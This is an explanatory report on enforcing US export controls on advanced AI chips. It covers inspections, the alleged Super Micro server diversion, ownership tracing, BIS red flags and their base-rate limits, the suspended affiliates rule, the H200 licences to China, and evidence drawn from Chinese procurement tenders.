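Agents also needed a better grasp of the technology. More than three-quarters of those who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics or telecommunications. Most found computers among the easier items to assess, but the Energy Department's specialists had said that an owner could easily hide a computer's use. Only five of the 25 foreign companies that GAO visited or spoke to had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to obey.

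Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of the visits, which were one of several sources of information. That fairly describes how the department used them. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment visit, although they admitted that their database could not trace where a case had started.

### The Super Micro prosecution

An inspector may also count fake machines. On 19 March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server builder Super Micro (Fortune, 2026). The same day, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing Liaw, senior employee Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun of conspiring to divert Nvidia-based servers to China. Super Micro is not a defendant. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun, according to Converge Digest.

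Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers and customers in China to place orders through a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Super Micro typically assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to Company-1. According to CFO Dive's summary of the charges, a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Super Micro's sales records would have shown a completed delivery to a customer in a permitted country.

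Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that "most" of these servers went to China, so Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth did. Its study *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that prosecutors put a figure only on shipments worth $510 million, which they say went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. Many news reports nevertheless treat the full $2.5 billion as the value of what reached China. Epoch AI's range is a reasonable reading of the charges, but no court has yet tested the upper part of it.

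The defendants allegedly hid the missing servers by setting up non-working replicas in Company-1's warehouses. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance staff saw replicas during audits, and the deception extended to a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers moving labels from real servers to replicas. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

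Comparing serial numbers would not expose this, because the numbers on the wrong machines would match the inspector's list. A rough estimate of Company-1's capacity might have exposed it. According to the indictment, Company-1 could neither store nor use the quantities it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1's purchases contained about 80,000 chips, which would fill 10,000 eight-GPU servers. Each server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so running them all would take around 100 megawatts, as much as a large data centre. Anyone who compared the orders with Company-1's electricity supply could have seen the problem without inspecting the hardware. Officials evidently had some suspicion, since Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

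In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break the export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country (AsiaOne, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the diversion happened broadly as prosecutors describe, but it does not establish what Liaw knew or how many servers arrived in China.

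### Making the count harder to fake

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment runs, which would expose non-working replicas, examine labels for tampering, and check company representatives' identities against names submitted in advance. A smuggler could still put a copied label on a cheaper machine that does run. To catch this, an inspector could request an attestation from a powered-on chip, the signed proof of identity that location checks also use. Because attestation takes longer than reading a label, Avellar and Grunewald would screen with serial numbers and confirm with attestation.

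The inspector must confirm that the signed reply comes from the machine in the room, not from another over the network. Boxed servers in a warehouse, like those Company-1 supposedly held, would first have to be unpacked and plugged in. Testing a few at random would still have been worthwhile in that case, because prosecutors describe thousands of dummy servers.

Travel also adds to the cost of inspections, and video could replace some of it. One version uses fixed cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to monitor nuclear material. Each camera would carry a digital certificate proving which device made the recording, and would be in view of another camera so that nobody could tamper with it unseen. In the other version, a data centre employee carries a camera while an auditor directs the tour live. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server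 opened, or have the employee hold up a code the auditor has just made up.

Unpredictable instructions make it hard to substitute a recording for live video, but software can now alter live video convincingly, and the company still controls the building. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video as less effective than a visit. A video tour might suit a data centre with a good record, or help an official decide whether a suspicious location reading justifies a visit.

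People outside BIS could also make the visits. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, which it does not do now. CNAS recommends encouraging countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and India to run their own checks, with BIS training their officers. Britain, France and Germany set a precedent in the 1990s, when they refused to let American officials inspect computers but did the checks themselves and passed on the results. This arrangement depends on how much the host government wants to find violations by companies that employ its citizens.

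### Asking for a chip back

CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS order owners to send in chips for inspection, instead of sending inspectors to the site. BIS would choose the chips by picking serial numbers at random from a central chip registry. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check each chip's identity, look for tampering and send it back. If a chip did not arrive, BIS would investigate or visit the site.

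The method relies on sampling. Suppose that *S* chips are on the registry and smugglers have taken *N* of them. A randomly chosen chip is still in its proper place with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, so the chance that *n* chosen chips are all in place is (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. For BIS to have a probability *p* of picking at least one smuggled chip, it needs:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 of the million chips on the registry had been smuggled, inspectors would need to check about 229 chips at random for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. CNAS would repeat the exercise every six months, making roughly 460 requests a year, or about one for every 2,000 chips. It estimated that this would cost about $11 million a year, mostly for staff, including capacity for many more requests.

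The method can reveal large-scale smuggling but will usually miss a small operation. If smugglers had taken 500 of the million chips, the same 229 requests would have about an 11 per cent chance of including one. CNAS accepted this because it was concerned with the thousands of chips that a leading AI developer needs. Officials could improve the odds by sampling more heavily from risky buyers and rarely from trusted cloud companies.

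Data centres could probably tolerate the disruption. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year mentioned earlier, staff already remove about nine of every 2,000 chips each year. A return programme would add one more removal, and BIS could lend the owner a spare chip in the meantime. The rate is only approximate because it comes from a single site with about five replacements a year, but even if the true rate were half as high, the requests would add little to ordinary maintenance.

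The deadline is less reliable than the arithmetic. CNAS assumes that nobody could bring a chip back from China in time without great difficulty or a high risk of detection. But a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a two-day deadline makes the trip inconvenient but still possible. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use a recognised courier, whose receipts show where a parcel started. They also warn that an owner might send a replica or a different chip with a false serial number, so embassies would need trained staff and secure storage. They suggest starting with a few posts in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

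### Declared and undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that accurate checks can still miss a whole programme. In the 1980s the IAEA mainly visited facilities that governments had declared to it and checked their records of nuclear material against what was there. Iraq accepted these inspections while running a secret weapons programme outside its declared activities. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the agency failed to detect the programme partly because it relied on routine visits to known facilities. The accounts at a declared reactor could balance because the secret work did not depend on material taken from it. The IAEA later began to assess each country as a whole, using many kinds of information about its nuclear capabilities to decide where and how to inspect.

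Even if BIS visited every data centre in its records and found every chip in place, it would learn nothing about a cluster in China whose owner had bought chips through companies BIS had never heard of.

Unlike uranium, which a country can mine on its own territory, controlled American chips come from a handful of designers, who give each chip a serial number. If a registry tracked every chip from the factory through each resale, any chip in a secret cluster would be missing from a declared site, and inspectors might ask to see it in a random check. A diverter would need replicas to replace the missing chips only if inspectors had a list of serial numbers to check.

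No such registry exists. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that resellers and foreign governments would cooperate everywhere, and the registry would not cover chips that China makes for itself. For now, inspectors have to choose which building to visit using evidence from outside it, beginning with who owns the company that bought the chips.

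## Ownership and leadership records

A seller may at first know only the name of the company placing the order. Whether the sale needs a licence can depend on who owns that company two or three levels up, so someone has to trace its owners. Many of the records are public, including company registers, annual reports and lists of restricted parties. Searching them costs far less than visiting a data centre, and an exporter can do it before shipping the chips.

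### From a name to a controller

An analyst first identifies the company that placed the order. The English names of Asian companies are often loose translations, and several firms can share one, so the analyst looks for a registration number. In China this is an 18-character code that stays the same when a company changes its name. The analyst can use the number to find the company's entry in the official register, which normally lists its date of formation, registered address and directors, and in many countries its shareholders.

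Suppose a Malaysian company orders 500 servers. Its register entry lists one shareholder, a holding company in Singapore. The Singapore register shows that an engineer owns 20% of the holding company and a firm in Shenzhen owns the other 80%. The Shenzhen firm belongs to a group headquartered in Beijing. That group is the ultimate parent, so the seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to the Malaysian company, even though China appears nowhere in the Malaysian entry.

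In practice, ownership often cannot be traced all the way to the top of the chain. The British Virgin Islands and the Cayman Islands do not put shareholders' names on an open register. Elsewhere, the registered shareholder may be a nominee, who holds the shares for someone else under a private contract. The entry is then legally correct but does not reveal the beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or profits from the company. An analyst investigating an old sale also needs to know who owned the buyer on the day of the order, and a current register extract may name someone who bought the company later.

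When analysts cannot trace a buyer's shareholders any further, they look for companies that share its address, telephone number or a director. A match is stronger evidence of a connection when few unrelated companies would share the same detail. Thousands of firms can be registered at one agent's office, but the same private mobile number in two companies' filings is good evidence that the same people set up both. Singapore requires every company to have at least one director who lives there, so agencies supply residents who sit on the boards of many otherwise unconnected companies. A shared director would be much more significant if they also managed purchasing for a firm on the Entity List.

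According to Avellar and Grunewald, exporters usually collect a customer's address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, but only sometimes compare these with a local register. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also require the full ownership structure with percentages, the names of beneficial owners, directors and top executives, and the addresses where the chips will run. The exporter would then check all these names against the Entity List and four other US lists of restricted parties. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen can automate much of this work.

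Avellar and Grunewald rate these enhanced checks as moderately effective, based on their own judgement rather than a test. A platform with incomplete or outdated records can miss a buyer who has hidden behind several companies. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors confirm that exporters have made the checks, perhaps for every customer who buys more than a set number of chips in a year. An exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting such a customer, so BIS would have to compare the reports with its own licence and shipment records.

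### The red flags of May 2025

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS listed 11 red flags for sales of AI chips and, separately, points that sellers should look into. Those points include whether the customer was incorporated after October 2022, whether its ultimate parent is in China, and whether its line of business fits the order. Each of these three closely matches a red flag.

Like the incorporation date, a customer's purchase history can raise a flag if the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022 or its purchases rose sharply afterwards. The reasoning is that the controls created demand for middlemen, many of whom would be new to the trade. However, demand for AI chips also rose around the world after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the controls began. Most of the cloud companies formed to meet this demand would also raise the flag, so the timing alone is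 weak evidence.

Ownership raises a red flag when the seller cannot find out, or the buyer will not say, where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If the buyer turns out to have a Chinese parent, the sale needs a licence, however respectable the buyer may be.

BIS warns about large deliveries to organisations whose business would not normally use the chips, such as freight forwarders, mail centres and shops that do not sell electronics.

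Several other flags concern a company's physical and public presence. The delivery address may be a home, or the end user's address a law firm or virtual office. The buyer may share an address with a restricted party, have almost no presence online, or have English and local-language websites that differ suspiciously. BIS also suggests asking new customers for a copy of their business licence and checking whether their telephone number matches the country where they claim to be.

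A seller should also find out whether the data centre has enough power, cooling and space for the servers, since a properly registered company may still have nowhere to run them. BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 10 megawatts is enough for roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips.

### Comparing the order with the business

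In a line-of-business check, the customer declares what it will use the chips for, and an auditor compares the declaration with registry filings, annual reports and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a mismatch in which a biological research laboratory uses an unusually large amount of computing. A mismatch can also be financial. If a company had revenue of $2 million last year and now orders 4,000 chips, worth almost $150 million at the price of about $37,000 per chip mentioned earlier, the seller has good reason to ask who is paying for them.

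There may be a satisfactory answer, because start-ups often spend investors' or lenders' money long before they have much revenue, and companies change their business. CoreWeave, now one of the largest American AI cloud companies, began by mining cryptocurrency, so an auditor who had looked only at its early business would have found its later orders hard to explain.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because a moderately well-resourced buyer can defeat it by setting up or acquiring a front company in a plausible line of business. A firm that describes itself as a cloud provider can justify almost any number of chips. The check could also miss small orders, because they suggest applying it only above a certain quantity of chips or computing time. They acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need an exceptional amount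 of computing, so the check could miss those too. Because customers can falsify the documents they submit, Avellar and Grunewald would leave the work to auditors who know the local records.

### The 50% affiliates rule

An organisation on the Entity List can own others that are not on it. Traditionally, BIS did not treat a legally separate subsidiary as listed, although it warned sellers that such a subsidiary might pass goods to its parent. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025, extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It applied to the Entity List, the Military End-User List and certain parties under Treasury sanctions.

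Suppose that a listed firm, A, owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. B falls under the same restrictions as A because A owns at least half of it. C falls under them too, because B is now restricted and owns exactly half of C.

Multiplying the two holdings gives 60% × 50% = 30%, which is A's indirect share of any profits that C pays out. The rule is meant to track control, so it does not use this figure. With 60% of the votes in B, A can decide how B casts its half of the votes in C, so A's power over C does not shrink in proportion to its share of the profits.

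The cut-off can also produce odd results. If A owns 40% of company D, and D owns all of company E, A's indirect share of E is 40%, which is more than its share of C. But the rule covers neither D nor E, because A owns less than 50% of D. If a second listed firm bought 10% of D, the two holdings would total 50% and the rule would cover both D and E.

A may still control D with 40% of the shares. If thousands of small investors who seldom vote own the rest, A will probably win every shareholders' vote. An agreement might also give A the right to appoint most of the board. Contracts can give control without any shares, and many Chinese internet companies with foreign investors use them to control the businesses that hold their Chinese operating licences. A 40% holding did not trigger the restrictions automatically, but BIS treated a significant minority holding by a listed party as a red flag,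 so a seller who found A's stake would still have had to ask questions.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the US-China trade truce. The rule did not apply as of early December 2026, but a seller planning a delivery in February 2027 would be unwise to ignore it. Its terms could also change, because BIS has yet to consider the public comments on the original rule.

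The suspension of the Affiliates Rule matters less for advanced AI chips than it may seem, because they still need a licence when the ultimate parent is in China, whether or not anyone in the ownership chain is on a list. The rule would mainly have affected goods that otherwise need no licence and, for goods that do, the standard officials use to judge applications, since many Entity List entries carry a presumption of denial.

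The ultimate parent now matters more under BIS rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 restrictions on remote access depend on the parents of a data centre's customers as well as those of chip buyers. The exemption for American companies also depends on the parent, so tracing a company's ownership to the top shows whether it is exempt as well as whether it is restricted.

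### New Matrix and the H200 licences

In November 2026 The New York Times published an investigation of Chinese companies that BIS had cleared to buy or handle Nvidia's H200 chips. One of them, New Matrix, had permission to assemble the chips into servers. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a reprint of the investigation, describes New Matrix's listed address in a Beijing industrial park as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include the company, and two people at the park's management office had no record of it. New Matrix was 17 months old, and the reporters found very little about it online.

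Two of New Matrix's main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm, and to its founder, Li Bin, according to the summary of New York Times reporting in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

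An empty office is a bad sign, but Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another, and the reporters visited months after the approval. Officials may also have seen documents that the reporters had not. The records showing the ownership tie don't depend on when anyone visited, but an analyst has to be sure that a name in two records belongs to the same person. The founder of the Chinese carmaker NIO, for example, is also called Li Bin in Latin letters.

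Even if the match is right, a shared connection to Wise Road's companies does not establish that Wise Road owns New Matrix. The published account does not show that the fund holds half of the company, so the Affiliates Rule might not have covered New Matrix even if it had been in force. But a private seller who found that the company was new, had little public presence and had these owners would have had several reasons to inquire before shipping.

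New Matrix was the second approved company that the Times could not find at its listed address. In September the newspaper had reported that Maginfra's office appeared to be unused. Analysts link Maginfra to the server maker Inspur, which is also on the Entity List. The newspaper also reported that Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang had ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers.

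A BIS spokesman told the Times that the bureau carefully reviews every application for national security risks, imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures don't show what BIS knew about New Matrix. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo argued that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, and said that China had strictly limited imports of the H200.

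Others doubt that the review was thorough. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, said she had "a ton of concerns" about whether Commerce and Nvidia were doing enough to make sure buyers kept to the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who alleged that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Rushed reviewers could more easily miss an owner two levels up, but these accounts do not show that this happened with New Matrix.

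The number of chips involved is also unclear, because the reporting gives no quantity for New Matrix, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026). New Matrix is an assembler and would presumably pass the finished servers to customers, so a complete check would have to trace those customers too.

Chinese users seem to have received far fewer chips than the roughly 879,000 that BIS approved. Several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. If Tencent is one of them, it has received about one-fifteenth of the 150,000 chips BIS approved for it. Nvidia told Reuters in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

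According to another Reuters report, mentioned by Times of AI, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if this figure is right, many more chips have left American control than the deliveries to internet companies suggest. China's import limits might explain why the chips had not moved on to the mainland.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, complained in the same AsiaOne article that over 30% of the chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD total 272,000 chips, or 31% of all those approved, but these may not all have been shipped. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had cleared their licences.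 An official checking those buyers against the list at the time would have found no match, although the ties that later put them on it may already have been visible in other records.

### Why most flagged buyers may be honest

Few buyers divert chips, so even with a good red flag, most of the companies flagged may be innocent. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 buyers are diverting chips, and a red flag marks 80% of the diverters and 10% of the other buyers. It would mark 16 diverters and 98 innocent buyers. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published error rates for the BIS red flags.

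| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting chips | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 flagged buyers, 16 (about 14%) are diverting chips. A seller who refused all 114 would turn away about six honest customers for every diverter and still supply the four diverters who weren't flagged.

Investigators could add a second flag of the same quality and investigate only the buyers with both. If the two flags are independent, the second correctly marks 80% of the 16 diverters with the first flag, or 12.8 on average, and wrongly marks 10% of the 98 honest buyers with the first flag, or 9.8. Diverters then make up 12.8 ÷ (12.8 + 9.8), or about 57%, of the buyers with both flags. However, investigators now miss about seven of the 20 diverters instead of four.

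The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that a buyer is a diverter start at 1 to 49. A diverter is eight times as likely as an honest buyer to raise the flag (80% against 10%), so after one flag the odds are 8 to 49. A second independent flag multiplies them by eight again, making them 64 to 49.

In practice, flags are rarely independent, because one ordinary fact can set off several. A company that started last year will have been incorporated after October 2022 and bought no chips before then. It will probably also have a sparse website and few public accounts. An investigator who counts these as four flags has learned little more than that the company is new.

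Suppose that, among buyers who raise the first flag, half of the honest ones (instead of one in ten) and 90% of the diverters also raise the second. Each flag by itself is as accurate as before, since the second still catches 80% of all diverters and marks 10% of all honest buyers. But now 14.4 diverters and 49 honest buyers raise both flags, so only about 23% of the buyers who raise both are diverters. An analyst who assumed the flags were independent would put that share at 57%.

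New Matrix's age and its faint traces online are closely connected, and its absence from the building's directory may also be due to its being new. The owners' links to Wise Road are more informative because most new companies have no such links. An investigator who already has two flags related to a buyer's age should look next at something unrelated to age, such as the buyer's electricity supply or who is paying.

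The proportion of buyers who divert chips matters as much as the quality of the flag. If 200 of the 1,000 buyers were diverters, a flag of the same quality would mark 160 of them and 80 honest buyers, so two-thirds of the flagged companies would be diverters. These checks therefore work better on a group already suspected on other evidence, such as the customers of a reseller whose earlier shipments disappeared. Diverters can also learn from published guidance to avoid the obvious signs, which would make the flags less useful over time.

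False alarms do little damage if they lead only to a question that an honest buyer can answer in a day, but the same error rate would be much harder to defend if every flagged company automatically lost its order.

### What an executive's past can show

Leadership records can reveal a connection that the share register does not. If a buyer's general manager also holds a senior post at a firm on the Entity List, the two organisations have an obvious way to coordinate. The evidence is stronger when the manager held both posts at the time of the order, when the manager has authority over purchasing, and when the buyer has concealed the connection.

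An earlier job is much weaker evidence. A founder who spent five years at a military research institute and left in 2010 may still have friends there, or may have left because they disliked it. An official can't tell which from the biography, or learn from it where the chips went or how they were used. Tom's Hardware describes executives of the companies in the Times investigation as often linked to sanctioned firms. "Linked" could mean anything from a current directorship to a job long ago, and an official would need to know which before giving the connection much weight.

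Some checks also treat a person's nationality or former employer as a warning sign. The objection is that this harms people and companies that have done nothing wrong. The calculation above supports that objection, because false alarms from such a sign are concentrated on certain buyers. A new cloud company in Singapore founded by Chinese engineers might be flagged for its age, its short record and its founders' earlier employers. Every cautious seller would see the same three flags, so the company could be refused repeatedly on largely the same information.

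The Justice Department ran into this problem with the China Initiative, a programme it began in 2018 against economic espionage and other offences it connected with China. It ended the programme in 2022 after widespread complaints of ethnic profiling. Prosecutors accused one defendant, the University of Tennessee engineering professor Anming Hu, of hiding his ties to a Chinese university while he worked on research for NASA. Hu lost his job. He did have the ties, but a judge acquitted him of fraud in 2021.

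Supporters of screening can argue that China's government has sought foreign technology through private companies and individuals, and that ignoring such connections would make concealment easy. That is a fair reason to ask about a director's current duties to a listed organisation, but it does not justify using citizenship as a substitute for the answer. The chip rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, not on its directors' birthplace or citizenship, so a Singaporean company with a Chinese chief executive is still Singaporean under those rules.

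A seller can respect this distinction by asking every buyer of a large number of chips the same questions about ownership and current posts, and by letting a flagged company correct a mistaken match. If an old military connection is the only concern, what the organisation has recently tried to buy may be better evidence. Chinese universities and state bodies often publish this information in tenders.

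## Tenders, papers and model reports

A tender is a public invitation to suppliers to bid for a contract. China's Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, requires public bodies to announce most of their larger purchases, to make suppliers compete and favouritism harder. A Chinese laboratory that wants a server with eight Nvidia chips may therefore have to publish a notice that researchers abroad can read. The law does not cover purchases involving state secrets. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buy under separate rules but also advertise many of their purchases on official websites.

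### Reading a procurement record

For a single purchase, a buyer may publish a notice of intent, then a tender with the technical requirements, and later an award notice with the winner's name and the price. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes a purchase that Tsinghua University in Beijing announced in July 2024. The record gave the project number, the winning bidder and the chip, an Nvidia H800 NVL with 94 GB of memory, and called for delivery within ten working days of signing. In January 2025, a logistics department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, announced that it intended to buy a server with eight H100s.

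The Tsinghua record is much better evidence that the buyer received chips, because a supplier had agreed to a deadline. The military announcement shows only what the department wanted. Even an award doesn't prove delivery, since the winner may be unable to find the chips and the buyer may then cancel or accept something else.

Analysts can search for a chip by name, but some buyers leave the name out, so analysts also compare the technical requirements with manufacturers' data sheets. Two useful figures are memory capacity and memory bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read its memory. Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, applied this method to tenders from at least seven Chinese institutions. Live in the Future's *Chinese Universities Ordered 'Domestic' AI Chips. The Specs Only Match Nvidia's H200* summarises their study, which found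 that several universities had asked for "domestic chips" with 141 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second (TB/s).

| Chip | Designer | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Nvidia | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| H20, standard version | Nvidia | 96 GB | about 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 128 GB | about 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 64 GB | about 1.8 TB/s |

The requirements match the H200 but neither of the Huawei chips. Jilin University and Zhejiang University of Technology also named the H200, which supports the inference for them. It is less certain for the other buyers, because Nvidia also made a 141 GB version of the H20, its export-compliant chip for China. Henan University of Economics and Law asked for an "H20" with specifications well above the standard model's. Live in the Future treats this as a disguise, but the university may have wanted the 141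 GB version. A required processing speed would show which chip a buyer wanted, since an H200 is more than six times as fast as an H20.

The word "domestic" may refer to the server and not the chips inside it. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, found that procurement records often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers. Public buyers also had a new reason to use the word. On 5 November 2025, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025).

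### Counting chips in public purchases

In April 2024, Reuters reviewed hundreds of tenders and found that ten Chinese entities had recently obtained advanced Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte, as investingLive summarised. The tenders were worth between about $10,000 and $259,000 each and did not state what the chips were for. Reuters added that the tender databases covered only a fraction of purchases by Chinese state entities.

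That August, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published the results of a larger search it had done for The New York Times. It reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the Entity List. It is hard to judge whether 12 is a small number without knowing how many of the documents concerned computers.

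C4ADS later examined contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips in that period for 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million), or about $30,000 per chip. Seven eight-GPU servers would hold all 56.

In one published example, a state telecommunications institute bought four A100s, an Nvidia model from 2020, through a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. In another, Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards to operate a container terminal remotely. If C4ADS included tenders like this one in its total, "procured" is too strong a word for some of the 56. However, C4ADS (2026) concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. That seems right, because it counted only chips that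 the documents mentioned explicitly, and buyers often include GPUs in large orders for many products without naming them.

*Deep Learning* (2026), by the data company WireScreen, analysed 54 procurement records from Tsinghua University, covering contracts awarded between November 2025 and May 2026 for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards. The records could mean a few dozen cards or several hundred, so they are better evidence of how regularly Tsinghua tries to buy this hardware than of how much it has.

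Research papers can provide evidence of use, because researchers often name their hardware so that others can repeat the experiment. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* describes a paper by researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities, who trained a detector of AI-generated images on four H200s. Such a paper may not show who owned the chips or which country they were in, since the researchers may have rented them. Job advertisements can be more direct. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s. Reuters found dozens of Chinese universities and institutes that had bought H200s or tried to.

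### Universities tied to the military

Seven Chinese universities with close links to the defence industry are known as the Seven Sons of National Defence. The United States put two of them on the Entity List in 2001 and the other five in 2020. In March 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters that two of the seven had bought Super Micro servers containing A100s. Harbin Institute of Technology, which has worked on missiles and satellites, announced its purchase of a system with eight A100s in July 2025. Beihang University in Beijing announced its purchase of a workstation with four in March 2026. Two other Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips. It was not clear where the sellers had obtained the servers. Prosecutors had charged Super Micro's co-founder with smuggling the week before the report, but Baptista does not connect these servers to that case.

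A chip's age affects what its presence in China can prove. Nvidia sold the A100 for about two years before the 2022 controls, so a Chinese dealer could have imported A100s lawfully and sold them second-hand. Resale to a university on the Entity List could still break US rules, which also cover transfers within a foreign country, but the US government has little power to enforce them against a dealer in Harbin. H100s are harder to explain as lawful imports, because the controls took effect just as Nvidia was starting to ship them.

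The Wire China, a news magazine, searched WireScreen's database of procurement awards for the more than 120 Chinese companies in Nvidia's partner directory. Since 2022, at least 23 of the partners had won bids to supply organisations on the Entity List, including five of the Seven Sons. The average contract was worth about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000). One partner won contracts worth more than 7 million yuan from four of the universities. The largest was for servers with chips matching Nvidia specifications, though the records do not show whether the company delivered them.

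Only some of the tenders asked for Nvidia chips or an equivalent. One partner that had won military contracts told The Wire China that none of them had involved Nvidia products. Nvidia said any company may join its partner network, and that members do not necessarily receive its products. The figure of 23 is therefore a poor measure of diversion, but it gives Nvidia good reason to ask these partners who their customers are.

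Bloomberg reported that, by June 2026, at least seven universities that support the armed forces were seeking access to H200s. The schools of cyber security at Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, both among the Seven Sons, wanted to rent them. Bloomberg found no evidence of export violations and could not establish whether any university had succeeded. The know-your-customer condition in the January 2026 licensing rule addresses this kind of rental, so these notices could help officials check whether licensed buyers comply.

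### The data centres planned in Xinjiang

Plans for commercial data centres involve far larger numbers. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for some three dozen data centres in China's western deserts. The companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 centres in the last quarter of 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The companies wanted H100s and H200s, which they could not then legally buy. At about $37,000 per chip, the price mentioned earlier, 115,000 chips would cost about $4.3 billion.

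Bloomberg's reporters confirmed that construction was under way in Yiwu County, but not that any restricted chips were there. The documents didn't show how the companies would obtain the chips. People familiar with the American investigations knew of no smuggling network that could deliver more than 100,000 chips to one place, and two former senior officials estimated that there were about 25,000 restricted chips in China. Nvidia said that building data centres with smuggled older products made no business or engineering sense.

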